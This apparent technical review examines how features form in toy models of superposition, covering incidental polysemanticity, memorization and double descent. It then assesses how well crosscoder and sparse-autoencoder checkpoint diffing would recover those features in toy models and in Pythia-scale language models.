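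The ReLU may make this turning especially slow. When two columns are more than 90° apart, the loss pushes them back towards a right angle only on examples where both features are active, which occur with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one example in 10,000, so the last overlaps could take far longer to disappear than the columns take to grow.

Bal noticed the problem because the right answer was known. That check isn't available in a network with fewer dimensions than features, because some overlap is expected anyway. The best test there is to keep training and see whether the dimensionalities change. When features have unequal frequencies, no single step count suits them all, because at a given checkpoint the common features may have settled while the columns of the rare ones are still turning.

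## How starting weights and the amount of data change which features form

Two runs on the same task can form different features because they start from different random weights or train on different examples. Judging by the growth law, starting weights could decide which features a narrow network leaves out. They can also make features share space even when the network has room for all of them.

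### Sharing a neuron by chance

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is that the network has more features than neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) describes a second cause, which operates even when the network has at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n).

Their network is the toy model without biases, and each training example has exactly one active feature, with value 1. They also add an L1 penalty, which raises the loss in proportion to the absolute size of the hidden activations. The loss is

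L = Σ_i [ (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i·W_j)² + γ Σ_k |W_ik| ]

where W_ik is the weight of feature i on neuron k and γ is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, rotating the hidden space would change nothing, so it would mean little to say that two features share a neuron. With it, a column of length 1 costs γ if it lies on one neuron and γ√m if it spreads evenly over all m.

If we ignore interference and constant factors, each nonzero weight changes as

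d|W_ik|/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²)|W_ik| − γ

Feature benefit pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes all of them down by the same amount. Weights above γ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. This threshold rises as the column's length approaches 1, and after a time of order 1/γ only one nonzero weight remains. It is usually the weight that started largest.

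With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of having their largest starting weights on the same neuron, so there are about n²/2m such pairs. In half of them, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and that neuron can't keep representing both. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the ReLU removes the interference and the neuron keeps representing both as an antipodal pair. Lecomte and colleagues therefore expect about n²/4m polysemantic neurons.

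In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of shared neurons closely followed the formula, including the factor of 1/4. The formula gives 64 shared neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. It gives one only at 16,384 neurons, so adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent accidental sharing.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar number in its proof that a sparse autoencoder can recover the true features under certain conditions. The proof assumes at least n² neurons, so that every feature has a neuron that starts out focused on it alone. Starting weights can therefore affect a researcher's estimate of the features as well as how the network itself arranges them.

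The experiment's obvious weakness is that no two features are ever active together, so an antipodal pair does not increase the loss. One reader commented that polysemanticity would probably drop to zero if features occurred together often enough and training lasted long enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect was worth measuring.

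A short calculation suggests that the penalty would keep a pair of features on the same neuron even if they sometimes occurred together. To separate them, one feature has to grow a weight on a free neuron. A tiny weight ε there changes the reconstruction error only in proportion to ε² but raises the penalty in proportion to ε, so gradient descent removes it. If co-occurrence prevents sharing, it probably does so earlier, while each column is still spread over many neurons.

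Shi and colleagues note that noise can also preserve these accidental arrangements, and that the mechanism has been observed in trained models as well as established in stylized settings. Lecomte and colleagues note that L1 penalties are not very common in practice. They leave open how much polysemanticity in real networks is accidental, and whether the final weights are enough to determine this or the training history is needed.

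They also propose, but don't test, splitting a neuron that two features share by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy and continuing training. If each feature then kept whichever copy had the larger weight for it, the two features would end up on different copies about half the time.

### What changes with the seed

A random seed fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights. With two hidden dimensions, some seeds lead to worse solutions than others. For *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues, like Elhage and colleagues, therefore trained some of their networks several times and kept the best. They occasionally saw points settle on two circles of different sizes that failed to merge. The problem was much smaller with more than three hidden dimensions.

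Starting biases also matter. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compared an L1 penalty with starting the biases at negative values. The negative biases made neurons about as specific to single features as the best L1 penalty did, with a lower loss. Unlike the penalty, the starting biases change only the path that training takes, not which solutions are best.

Some properties should vary less between seeds than others. Under the growth law, a feature's frequency affects when it forms far more than its starting weights do, so features that differ greatly in frequency should form in a similar order in every run. Their directions will differ, because the hidden space can rotate freely. Their neighbours may also differ, unless strong correlations in the data fix them, as in the classifiers described earlier. If several features are interchangeable and the network is too narrow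 to represent all of them, the ones it represents can also change between runs.

### Storing examples instead of features

Elhage and colleagues gave their networks an unlimited supply of new examples. Henighan and colleagues trained the same model on fixed sets of N examples. They used 10,000 equally important features with a density of 0.001, so about ten features were active in each example, and they rescaled every example to length 1. Most of their networks had two hidden dimensions. They trained each network for 50,000 updates, using the whole training set for each update.

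With few examples, the columns of W formed a disorderly scatter. The hidden vectors of the training examples, h_a = Wx_a, formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. To measure this, Henighan and colleagues applied the dimensionality formula to examples:

D(x_a) = ‖h_a‖² / Σ_b (ĥ_a·h_b)²

Here ĥ_a is h_a rescaled to length 1. In a polygon of N examples in two dimensions, each example has a dimensionality of 2/N.

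Examples can take the place of features because they hardly overlap. Two examples share 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01 active features on average, so about 99% of pairs share none. If no two training examples share a feature, the network can send each example a to any chosen hidden vector v_a by setting

W = Σ_a v_a x_aᵀ

A feature i that is active only in example a then has the column x_{a,i}v_a, where x_{a,i} is its value in that example. All the active features of one example therefore point in the same direction. With a bias of −c·x_{a,i}, the output for feature i is

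x_{a,i} ReLU(v_a·h − c)

The whole example behaves like a single feature with a bias of −c. For N examples in a regular polygon (with N at least 4), perfect reconstruction requires ‖v_a‖² to be at least 1/(1 − cos(360°/N)). This minimum is about 1.4 for 5 examples and 46 for 30, so memorizing more examples requires much longer vectors. In the experiments, the lengths peaked at around 30 examples and fell rapidly in the middle range of dataset sizes. Weight decay may be part of the reason.

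In the same construction, the features' own dimensionalities can be misleading. Each example's dimensionality is divided among its active features in proportion to their squared values. With five examples, each has a dimensionality of 2/5, but its roughly ten active features average only 1/25, so someone who measured only the features would conclude that the network represents almost nothing.

With about 5,000 examples or more, the network represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. The five features' dimensionalities were noticeably below 2/5, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to the other 9,995 columns each adding a small amount to the denominator.

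Between these two regimes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern, and the loss on new examples peaked at about 1.01, slightly worse than the loss of 1 for a network that always outputs zero. As the training set grows, the loss on new examples rises before it falls, a pattern called double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged this loss over four random training sets of each size to check that the peak was not due to chance.

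The targets contain no noise, since the network only has to copy its input. Henighan and colleagues say the unavoidable error from squeezing 10,000 features into two dimensions plays the role of noise. This fits Rylan Schaeffer's explanation that double descent doesn't require noise, only that the best possible model in the class makes errors.

The peak also appeared in wider networks. When Henighan and colleagues varied both the amount of data (N) and the number of hidden dimensions (m), they found regions where increasing either one raised the test loss. In networks with four hidden dimensions, longer training and weaker weight decay both made the peak larger, while raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 1.0 removed it.

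### When the network switches to features

Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes in a replication published with the paper, but his networks needed about 20,000 examples to learn features, compared with 5,000 in the original. His test loss peaked at values as high as 5,000. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the differences, so the exact location and height of the peak are unreliable.

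Jermyn then tested two explanations for the switch. If weight decay caused the switch by stopping the network from storing more examples, stronger weight decay should make it happen at smaller dataset sizes. He found no such shift. If the switch instead required each feature to occur several times in different combinations, it should depend on Np, the expected number of times a feature occurs. Networks with very different sparsities did switch at a similar value, roughly 10 occurrences per feature. With more hidden dimensions, the curves lined up less well.

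Another replication, *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent* by Marius Hobbhahn, used 1,000 features at a density of 0.01. The peak came at a training set one-tenth the size, and its location was the same across seeds. Hobbhahn attributes the shift to having one-tenth as many features, but he also made each feature ten times as frequent. Jermyn's result suggests that the change in frequency caused the shift. Hobbhahn also found double descent in two other small networks, one with a ReLU in its hidden layer and one trained with cross-entropy loss.

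If the rule of about ten occurrences also holds for features of unequal frequency, the network would switch from storing examples to learning features at different dataset sizes for different features. A training set of 10,000 examples would contain a feature with p = 0.01 about 100 times and one with p = 0.0001 about once. The network could then learn the first as a feature while storing the second only as part of particular examples. The experiments used equally frequent features, so they don't test this.

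Jermyn showed that a network can store both examples and features. He repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000 examples. The network stored that example alongside four features, and the fifth feature disappeared. When he repeated more than five examples, the network stored five of them and no features.

We can roughly estimate how many times an example must be repeated before a model memorizes it. Suppose there are N training examples and n features, each active with probability p. Learning a feature helps on the Np examples where it occurs, while memorizing an example helps with all np of its active features each time it appears. If the example appears R times, these benefits are proportional to Np and Rnp, so the model should memorize it when R is larger than some multiple of N/n. In larger datasets, the boundary was near 0.4N/n, although the data were noisy and memorization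 took more repeats than this in smaller datasets.

Image generators make a similar switch from memorizing to generalizing as the dataset grows. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, with a separate model for each of many dataset sizes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, memorization started to fall at 4,000 training images and levelled off at 32,000. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found that larger models switch at larger dataset sizes because they can memorize more examples. Jermyn's rule for two-dimensional toy models, by contrast, depends only on how often features occur.

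### Dataset size is not training time

These experiments compare separate networks trained on datasets of different sizes, each measured at the end of training. The results therefore don't imply that a single network first memorizes examples and then replaces them with features.

Evidence from single runs is mixed. At N = 10,000, Jermyn saw some toy networks briefly learn features but lose them by the end of training. Networks close to memorizing a repeated example sometimes stored it for a while and then lost it.

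*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) studied diffusion models during training on synthetic data built from a hierarchy of rules. With 256 training examples, a model produced valid data only when it was copying those examples. With larger training sets, it produced new valid data before it started to copy, and the number of training steps before copying began grew in proportion to training set size. In grokking, described earlier, models instead memorize their training data before they generalize.

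### Recognizing a memorized example

A direction that appears early in training could therefore belong to a memorized example. In the toy model this is easy to check, because the columns of all the features in that example point the same way. In a real network the features are unknown, but the training examples are not. Chris Olah, in a comment published with the paper, proposed measuring how far any direction v can single out one example:

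D*(x_a) = max over v of (v·h_a)² / Σ_b (v·h_b)²

Olah tried it on an MNIST classifier with 512 hidden neurons. A few examples scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and they tended to be odd-looking digits. He was tempted to regard them as memorized but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn's follow-up, *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, reports that networks trained from different seeds ranked the examples similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87. But the ranking hardly changed during training and was already similar in a network with random weights. Agreement between seeds may therefore reflect which images are unusual rather than what the networks learned about them.

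Some algebra helps to explain this. If F = Σ_b h_b h_bᵀ is invertible, the maximum is h_aᵀF⁻¹h_a, the same leverage score that *Spectral Superposition* uses for features. Any invertible linear change to the hidden space leaves this score the same, so the measure doesn't change when training only rotates or stretches that space. The formula also removes the need to search for the best v numerically, as Hobbhahn did. Hobbhahn warned that an unfinished search gives curves that look meaningful but are wrong.

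Researchers who compare checkpoints can guard against these errors by including the untrained network, since a pattern already present there is not evidence of learning. Testing a new direction on held-out examples also helps, because a direction that represents a feature should respond to many of them, while one that stores a memorized example should respond strongly mainly to repeats or close copies of that example. Researchers also need a second run with a different seed to tell whether a feature's neighbours come from the data, because all the checkpoints of one run share the same starting weights.

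## How checkpoint diffing works and what it would report on a toy model

Checkpoint diffing compares the features found at two or more checkpoints. A language model has no matrix W to read features from, so researchers must estimate them from the activations.

### One code and a decoder for each checkpoint

A common tool for checkpoint diffing is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024 in the Transformer Circuits Thread. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads and rebuilds several sets of activations at once. Lindsey and colleagues took these sets from different layers or different models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) took them from different checkpoints of the same model in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*.

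The researcher first runs the same text through every checkpoint and records the activations at one layer. For each token, this gives one activation vector a_t per checkpoint t. Each checkpoint has its own encoder E_t, and the crosscoder adds up what the encoders produce:

f = σ(Σ_t E_t a_t + c)

The function σ sets weak entries to zero, so the code f is a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, a candidate feature that may or may not match a real feature of the network. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder V_t, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared code:

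â_t = V_t f + c_t

Column i of V_t is the direction of latent i at checkpoint t. The checkpoints share one code, so a latent responds to the same inputs at every checkpoint, but its direction and length can change between checkpoints.

Training minimizes the following loss:

L = Σ_t ‖a_t − â_t‖² + λ_s Σ_t Σ_i Ω(f_i ‖V_{i,t}‖)

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, and λ_s sets the strength of the penalty. Ω roughly counts the active latents, since it is 0 for an inactive latent and approaches 1 for a strongly active one. The decoder norm ‖V_{i,t}‖ appears inside Ω because a crosscoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the decoders.

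Suppose a feature forms between checkpoints 1 and 2. At checkpoint 2, its latent needs a long decoder vector to rebuild the activations. At checkpoint 1, where the feature is absent, a nonzero vector would increase both the reconstruction error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. Ge and colleagues therefore use the decoder norm as a proxy for how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint.

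In the ideal result for a toy model, the code f equals the input x, and the decoder V_t for checkpoint t equals W_t. The hidden vector at that checkpoint is W_t x, so the decoder rebuilds it exactly. Each feature's decoder norm is then the length of its column in W_t.

A real crosscoder determines a latent's decoder norms only up to a scale shared across checkpoints. Halving the latent's activations and doubling its decoder vectors at every checkpoint changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so only the relative change in its norm between checkpoints is informative. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which trains a crosscoder on the weights that turn a language model's final activations into word scores, describes the same freedom to rescale and cautions that the sparse code need not be unique in other respects either.

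### The check against linear probes

Ge and colleagues tested the proxy on Pythia-160M, using a crosscoder with 6,144 latents. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the checkpoint's activations whether the latent was active. The probe should make few errors if the checkpoint represents the feature clearly. The correlation between a latent's probe error and its decoder norm across checkpoints averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 between latents.

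The correlation of −0.867 between the norm and the probe error is good evidence that the norm carries information about the network, since it accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in probe error. But it is better evidence about when the two change than about how much. If the norm rose and the probe error fell in a single step at the same checkpoint, their correlation would be exactly −1 whatever the size of the steps.

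The labels for the probes also came from the crosscoder, so the check can't show whether a latent corresponds to one real feature, half of one, or a mixture of several. A probe trained to detect a mixture could have low error at exactly the checkpoints where the mixture's decoder vector is long.

Probe error and column length can also disagree. In a toy model with one active feature at a time, a probe could detect a feature with a column of length 0.01 as easily as one with a column of length 1, because the probe can scale up the signal. The two measures should agree better when many features are active, because the other features' signals can then easily hide that of a feature with a short column.

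### A chain of separate dictionaries

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use SAE-Track, a method that takes less compute. They train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint, initialize the next checkpoint's autoencoder with its weights, and repeat this through the end of training. Each later autoencoder needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. They then follow each latent by its index across all the autoencoders.

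In this method, only the inherited weights connect a latent to its predecessor, so the two can respond to different inputs. Xu and colleagues find latents whose meaning shifts across checkpoints. A shift could mean that the network changed, or that the autoencoder reassigned the latent to another feature. A crosscoder rules out such reassignment because all its decoders use the same code.

Xu and colleagues justify the chain by proving that activations change little in one training step if the gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small. But the bound on this change grows in proportion to the number of steps, and most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The bound is least reassuring around a sudden rearrangement, when a researcher most needs to match latents between checkpoints.

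They also measure how far a feature has formed without relying on the dictionary at every checkpoint. They take the 25 or so inputs that activate a latent most at the end of training and calculate how similar the network's activations on those inputs are to one another at each earlier checkpoint, using cosine similarity minus the average for random inputs. This measure ignores the activations' length. In a toy model with one active feature at a time, all the hidden vectors for a feature point the same way as soon as its column has any length, so the measure would be at its maximum before the feature had grown.

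### A square becomes a pentagon

The transition from four features in a square to five in a pentagon is a useful test case because every column is known before and after. The figures below are original calculations of what a perfect diff would show. Nobody has obtained them from a trained crosscoder. They use the polygons at which Chen and colleagues saw training stall, with one feature active at a time.

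| | Square | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Column length, each of the four old features | 1 | 1.170 |
| Column length, new feature | 0 | 1.170 |
| Angle between neighbours | 90° | 72° |
| Dimensionality, each old feature | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Dimensionality, new feature | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total dimensionality | 2 | 2 |

A perfect diff would show one new feature and four rotated ones. If the new feature enters midway between two corners and the hidden space doesn't rotate as a whole, the new feature's two neighbours rotate by 27° and the other two old features by 9°.

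Decoder norms alone would reveal the new feature but not the rotations. Researchers often compare two checkpoints using a relative decoder norm, which is a feature's norm at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its norms at both. With the pentagon checkpoint's norm as the numerator, the new feature scores 1 and the old ones score 1.170/2.170, or 0.54. A score near 0.5 means that a feature is about equally strong at both checkpoints, so the old features would look almost unchanged. The researcher would have to compare their directions to see that they had rotated to make room for a fifth.

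Total dimensionality would not reveal the event, because the new feature gains 0.4 and the four old ones lose 0.1 each, which leaves the total at 2. Ge and colleagues compute such a total by applying the dimensionality formula to a crosscoder's decoder vectors and adding up the results at each checkpoint. This can show that a network has begun to use more of its space, but not that space has shifted between features in a network that is already full.

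A high total also isn't evidence of an organized arrangement when vectors far outnumber dimensions, as in the narrow networks discussed earlier. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 latents in 768 dimensions, so even random directions of equal length would give about 99% of the maximum.

### Rescaled activations

Ge and colleagues scale the activations of every checkpoint to the same average length before training the crosscoder. This stops checkpoints with large activations from dominating the loss, but it changes what the decoder norms mean.

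In the square, one of the five features produces no hidden vector, so the average length is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the pentagon it is 1.170 × 0.5 = 0.585. Scaling both averages to 1 gives the old features lengths of 2.5 in the square and 2.0 in the pentagon, so their decoder norms would fall by 20% even though their columns grew by 17%. Ge and colleagues saw a similar effect in a GPT-2 model, where large position signals early in training reduced the apparent norms of other features.

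Rescaling matters most when the comparison includes the untrained network. A toy model's starting columns are short and random, but they already give each feature its own direction. If every column grew from 0.03 to 1, the rescaled lengths at the start and end would be identical. A diff would make the features appear to have existed from the beginning and only changed direction, even though their columns grew from almost nothing. The untrained network is still a useful baseline, but a long decoder vector at that checkpoint doesn't mean the network has learned the feature.

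### Gaps between checkpoints

A diff shows the net change between two checkpoints. If a toy network passed through a square and then a pentagon arrangement of features between them, the diff would not show which came first. It would also miss any feature that formed and disappeared in that interval.

A wide gap between checkpoints also makes gradual change look sudden. Ge and colleagues chose 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Their last eight are about 13,700 steps apart, so a feature that took 5,000 steps to form late in training could seem to appear all at once. When a feature rises abruptly between neighbouring checkpoints, we know only that the change took no longer than the gap.

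The memory and computation a crosscoder needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. When Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis with every other checkpoint removed, the overall trends were nearly identical, though at lower time resolution.

### Norms that never reach zero

In practice, Ge and colleagues do not use exactly the same code at every checkpoint. If z_i is the input to latent i's activation function, the latent is active at checkpoint t only if

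z_i ‖V_{i,t}‖ > θ_i

where θ_i is a learned threshold. A latent with a short decoder therefore needs a stronger input to activate. This prevents latents from becoming permanently inactive at some checkpoints and improves reconstruction, but Ge and colleagues note that it leaves small positive norms where a feature is truly absent.

The penalty shrinks the decoder only while the latent is active. By the inequality, the latent is never active at a checkpoint once ‖V_{i,t}‖ falls below θ_i divided by the largest z_i, so neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty can shrink the decoder further. The remaining length depends on the threshold and is not evidence about the network.

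Ge and colleagues deal with this by counting a latent as present only when its norm exceeds 0.3. This threshold is sensible, but it hides the slow start of a feature's growth, which can make the feature's appearance look more abrupt than it was. If decoder norms equalled column lengths, a feature that followed the growth law from a squared length of 0.001 would stay below the threshold for the first two-thirds of the time it takes to reach half strength.

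### One feature split into several

A crosscoder can also represent one lasting feature with separate latents at different checkpoints. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all responded to long passages of repeated text. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly during training, and no two were present at the same time. If each latent were a separate feature, this would mean that three features replaced one another.

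Ge and colleagues searched for similar latents in crosscoders of different sizes. After step 2,000, almost exactly one of these latents was present at each checkpoint, but crosscoders with larger dictionaries had more of them in total over training, and so more replacements of one latent by another. They describe this splitting of a feature into successive latents as rare and found it mainly among latents that are active very often. They think it probably reflects small, real changes in which inputs activate the feature.

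Splitting can happen even without such changes, because the penalty doesn't discourage it. Suppose a feature has activation f and decoder norms v₁ and v₂ at two checkpoints. A single shared latent adds Ω(fv₁) + Ω(fv₂) to the penalty. Two latents, each with a zero decoder at the other checkpoint, add the same amount, because Ω(0) = 0, and give the same reconstruction. Ge and colleagues argue that splitting wastes latents, which is true when latents are scarce, but a large dictionary may have some to spare. They also give all checkpoints the same starting decoders, which should encourage sharing.

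A crosscoder with five latents would have to share latents between the two checkpoints to reconstruct both the square and the pentagon perfectly. A crosscoder with nine could reconstruct them equally well with four latents for the square and five others for the pentagon. Its diff would show four features disappearing and five appearing, although the network kept four features and gained one.

### Shared features that look exclusive

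Splitting can make a feature that exists at two checkpoints seem to exist at only one, and so can shrinkage. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Minder and colleagues that an L1 penalty can cause both shrinkage and "latent decoupling", in which the same concept ends up in different latents for different models.

Shrinkage could easily lead a researcher to mistake a strengthening feature for a new one. Suppose a latent's code f equals the value of a feature drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the penalty on its decoder vector V is λ_s f‖V‖. The best decoder norm is then the feature's true length minus 0.75λ_s, or zero if that is negative. With λ_s = 0.3, a feature whose length grows from 0.3 to 1 between checkpoints has decoder norms of 0.075 and 0.775. Shrinkage thus raises the later checkpoint's share of the total norm from 77% to 91%.

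Many newer crosscoders replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, up to a fixed average number per input. This removes the shrinkage and changes the incentive to split a feature, since two separate latents use up two of the allowed activations and a shared latent uses one. However, Kassem and colleagues, who studied models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow task, argue that BatchTopK makes the crosscoder favour common, shared features over rare differences between models, because those differences contribute little to the reconstruction error. The same bias could make a checkpoint diff miss rare features that have just formed.

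### Correlated features merged into one

Correlated features complicate checkpoint diffing even when the network represents each of them. In the six-feature run described earlier, the features in each set of three switched on and off together. Suppose the three columns of a set are exactly parallel at an early checkpoint and at right angles to each other at a later one. Three latents can describe both checkpoints, but all three are then active at each, for a total of six. A crosscoder can reduce this total to four by using one latent for the whole set at the early checkpoint and three for its members at the later one.

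The diff would show one feature disappearing and three appearing, although all three columns were present throughout. The diff is arguably a better description than the column lengths, because the early network passes on only the sum of the three values, which isn't enough to distinguish them. A researcher comparing a diff with a toy model has to decide which description to treat as correct.

Merging can also hide directions that the network keeps separate. Suppose there are two antipodal pairs of features at right angles, with exactly one member of each pair active in every example and values drawn independently between 0 and 1. Four latents along the true feature directions reconstruct the hidden vectors perfectly, with total activations averaging 1. Four latents along the diagonals also reconstruct them perfectly, but their total activations average only 0.94. An L1 penalty therefore favours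 the diagonal latents, which each combine two features, and the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the merging.

### Tests with known features

Synthetic data can show how often such errors occur. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) generated activations for two imaginary models from 2,048 known concepts, each with a random direction in 256 dimensions. Each model had about 51 concepts that the other lacked. The second model's concept vectors were a randomly stretched, rotated and shifted version of the first's. A latent counted as recovering a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8, which almost never happens by chance in 256 dimensions.

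They trained crosscoders on 800 million pairs of activations and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The crosscoders consistently learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. In a checkpoint diff, a crosscoder whose own training stopped too early would therefore miss new features more often than old ones.

Jiralerspong and Bricken propose reserving some latents for each model and forcing their decoders for the other model to zero. This recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, particularly when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

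The fix is harder to apply to a long series of checkpoints. A feature could be present over any run of consecutive checkpoints, and 32 checkpoints contain 528 such runs, so reserving latents for each run would split the dictionary into very small groups.

They also compared two real models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with a standard crosscoder. Even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had, on average, only 89% of their decoder norm on Llama's side, and the 500 most specific to Qwen had only 83% on Qwen's. A researcher who called a feature new only if its norm for the other model was exactly zero would find almost none, so the count depends on the cut-off.

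The results also varied between crosscoders. Five runs of the version with reserved latents differed in random seed or in the number of latents reserved. One broad political feature appeared in all five runs, another in four, and some narrower ones in only two or three. A feature's absence from a single diff is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The synthetic test leaves out much of what happens in a toy model. Every concept either has a full-length direction or is missing, so the test can't show whether decoder norm tracks a half-formed feature. The directions that the two models share are also related by a single affine map (a linear map plus a shift). No affine map turns the square's four corners into four corners of the pentagon, because the square's diagonals share a midpoint, which an affine map would preserve, and no two diagonals of the pentagon share one. The test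 therefore doesn't show whether a crosscoder can follow features that rearrange in this way.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested the underlying dictionaries on a larger scale, but on one set of activations at a time and without crosscoders. Their data have 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with unequal frequencies, correlations and a hierarchy in which some features can occur only when a more general one does. They trained sparse autoencoders with fewer latents (4,096) than features because they expect language models also to have more features than a sparse autoencoder has latents.

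They then treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. The best autoencoder design reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and 1 is perfect. Linear probes trained with the true labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information, at least for common features, that the autoencoders didn't fully extract. The two scores don't cover exactly the same features, so the gap is approximate.

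Reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to whether a design had found the true features. The design that explained the most variance recovered them poorly, and as superposition increased, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse. Stronger correlations between features also raised the variance explained and slightly lowered the F1 score, which fits earlier evidence that autoencoders merge correlated features. Ge and colleagues found that a crosscoder reconstructs each checkpoint about as well as an autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone. This shows that sharing the code does little harm to reconstruction, but it doesn't show that the latents are the right ones.

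### The missing test

No published study seems to have trained a crosscoder on successive checkpoints of a toy model of superposition. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) comes close. It studies how networks lose features when they learn new tasks, first in a simplified model with known features and then in practical networks. But it uses crosscoders only on the practical networks, where the true features are unknown, and it warns against treating the crosscoders' latents as ground truth. In a 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model of diffing from chosen shared and exclusive factors, but they generated the activations directly rather than taking them from a network in training.

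A simple, direct test would be to train a toy model, save its weights around a known event, pass the same examples through every checkpoint and train a crosscoder on the hidden vectors. The columns of W_t would provide the ground truth for checking every latent at every checkpoint. The score should include how many features the crosscoder recovers, how many appearances and disappearances it falsely reports, and the error in its estimate of when each feature formed.

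The smallest toy models are unsuitable for matching latents to features by cosine similarity. In two dimensions, a threshold of 0.8 accepts any latent within about 37° of a feature, so five features arranged in a pentagon cover the whole circle and any random latent would count as a match. Elhage and colleagues' network with 400 features in 30 dimensions would be a better choice, because 0.8 is more than four standard deviations above the average similarity between random directions there.

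The test also needs a control in which the crosscoder receives the same checkpoint twice, so that every feature it reports as new or lost is an error. Repeating this control with larger dictionaries would show how much splitting comes from spare latents alone. Saving every step of such a small network takes very little storage, so the researcher could also widen the gap between checkpoints until the crosscoder no longer detected a known jump.

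## What diffing finds in language models, set against the toy results

Four studies follow features through the training of language models. Ge and colleagues use crosscoders, as does *Crosscoding Through Time*, while Xu and colleagues use a chain of sparse autoencoders. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) trains a single autoencoder on a model's final checkpoint and applies it to the earlier ones.

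| Study | Models | Checkpoints compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M, Pythia-6.9B | 32, all in one crosscoder |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 410M and 1.4B; GPT-2 small and medium | dozens, with one autoencoder each |
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B, BLOOM-1B | four per model, two or three at a time |
| Sawmya and colleagues | Pythia-12B | 25, all read with the final checkpoint's autoencoder |

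All four studies use Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. None was designed to test the toy model, so the evidence on most of its predictions is indirect.

### Sudden jumps

In toy models, individual features grow along S-curves, and whole arrangements of features sometimes change abruptly. Ge and colleagues found two groups of features in the middle layer of Pythia. "Initialization features" are already present in the randomly initialized network. Their decoder norms drop and recover suddenly around step 128, then gradually fade. "Emergent features" mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later steps. The time from first appearance to peak varies widely, so some features form suddenly and others gradually.

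The growth law for an isolated feature would produce this mixture at these checkpoints. Under that law, a feature takes about 1.9 times as many steps to reach 90% strength as to reach 10%. A feature that reached 10% at step 1,000 would pass 90% before the next checkpoint at step 2,000, so it would look sudden. One that reached 10% at step 50,000 would need until about step 97,000, so it would rise across about three of the late checkpoints and look gradual. Measuring time to peak may also exaggerate how gradual some features are, because a feature that is nearly complete at step 5,000 can reach its highest norm much later through small fluctuations.

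Xu and colleagues report that most features form gradually. Their similarity measure, taken over each feature's top contexts, rose smoothly. However, each curve averages about 300 pairs of contexts, so it would look smooth even if individual contexts switched abruptly at different times.

Sawmya and colleagues saw large jumps instead. Fewer than 3% of their labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99%. Their autoencoder has 512 latents and activates only one per input, so a small change in the model can switch which latent responds. It also contains only the final directions, so it would miss a feature that pointed elsewhere early in training. Some of these jumps probably come from the method, because Ge and colleagues found that features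 persist, which is hard to reconcile with a third of all concepts vanishing and then returning.

Induction heads are the best-known case of sudden formation. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that came after it will follow again. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that these heads form during a short stretch of training in which models abruptly get better at using earlier text.

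Ge and colleagues searched Pythia-6.9B for features that respond to this kind of repetition. The features appeared over a wide range of training steps, mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. The two results need not conflict, because a head could form quickly while the features that depend on it appear at different times.

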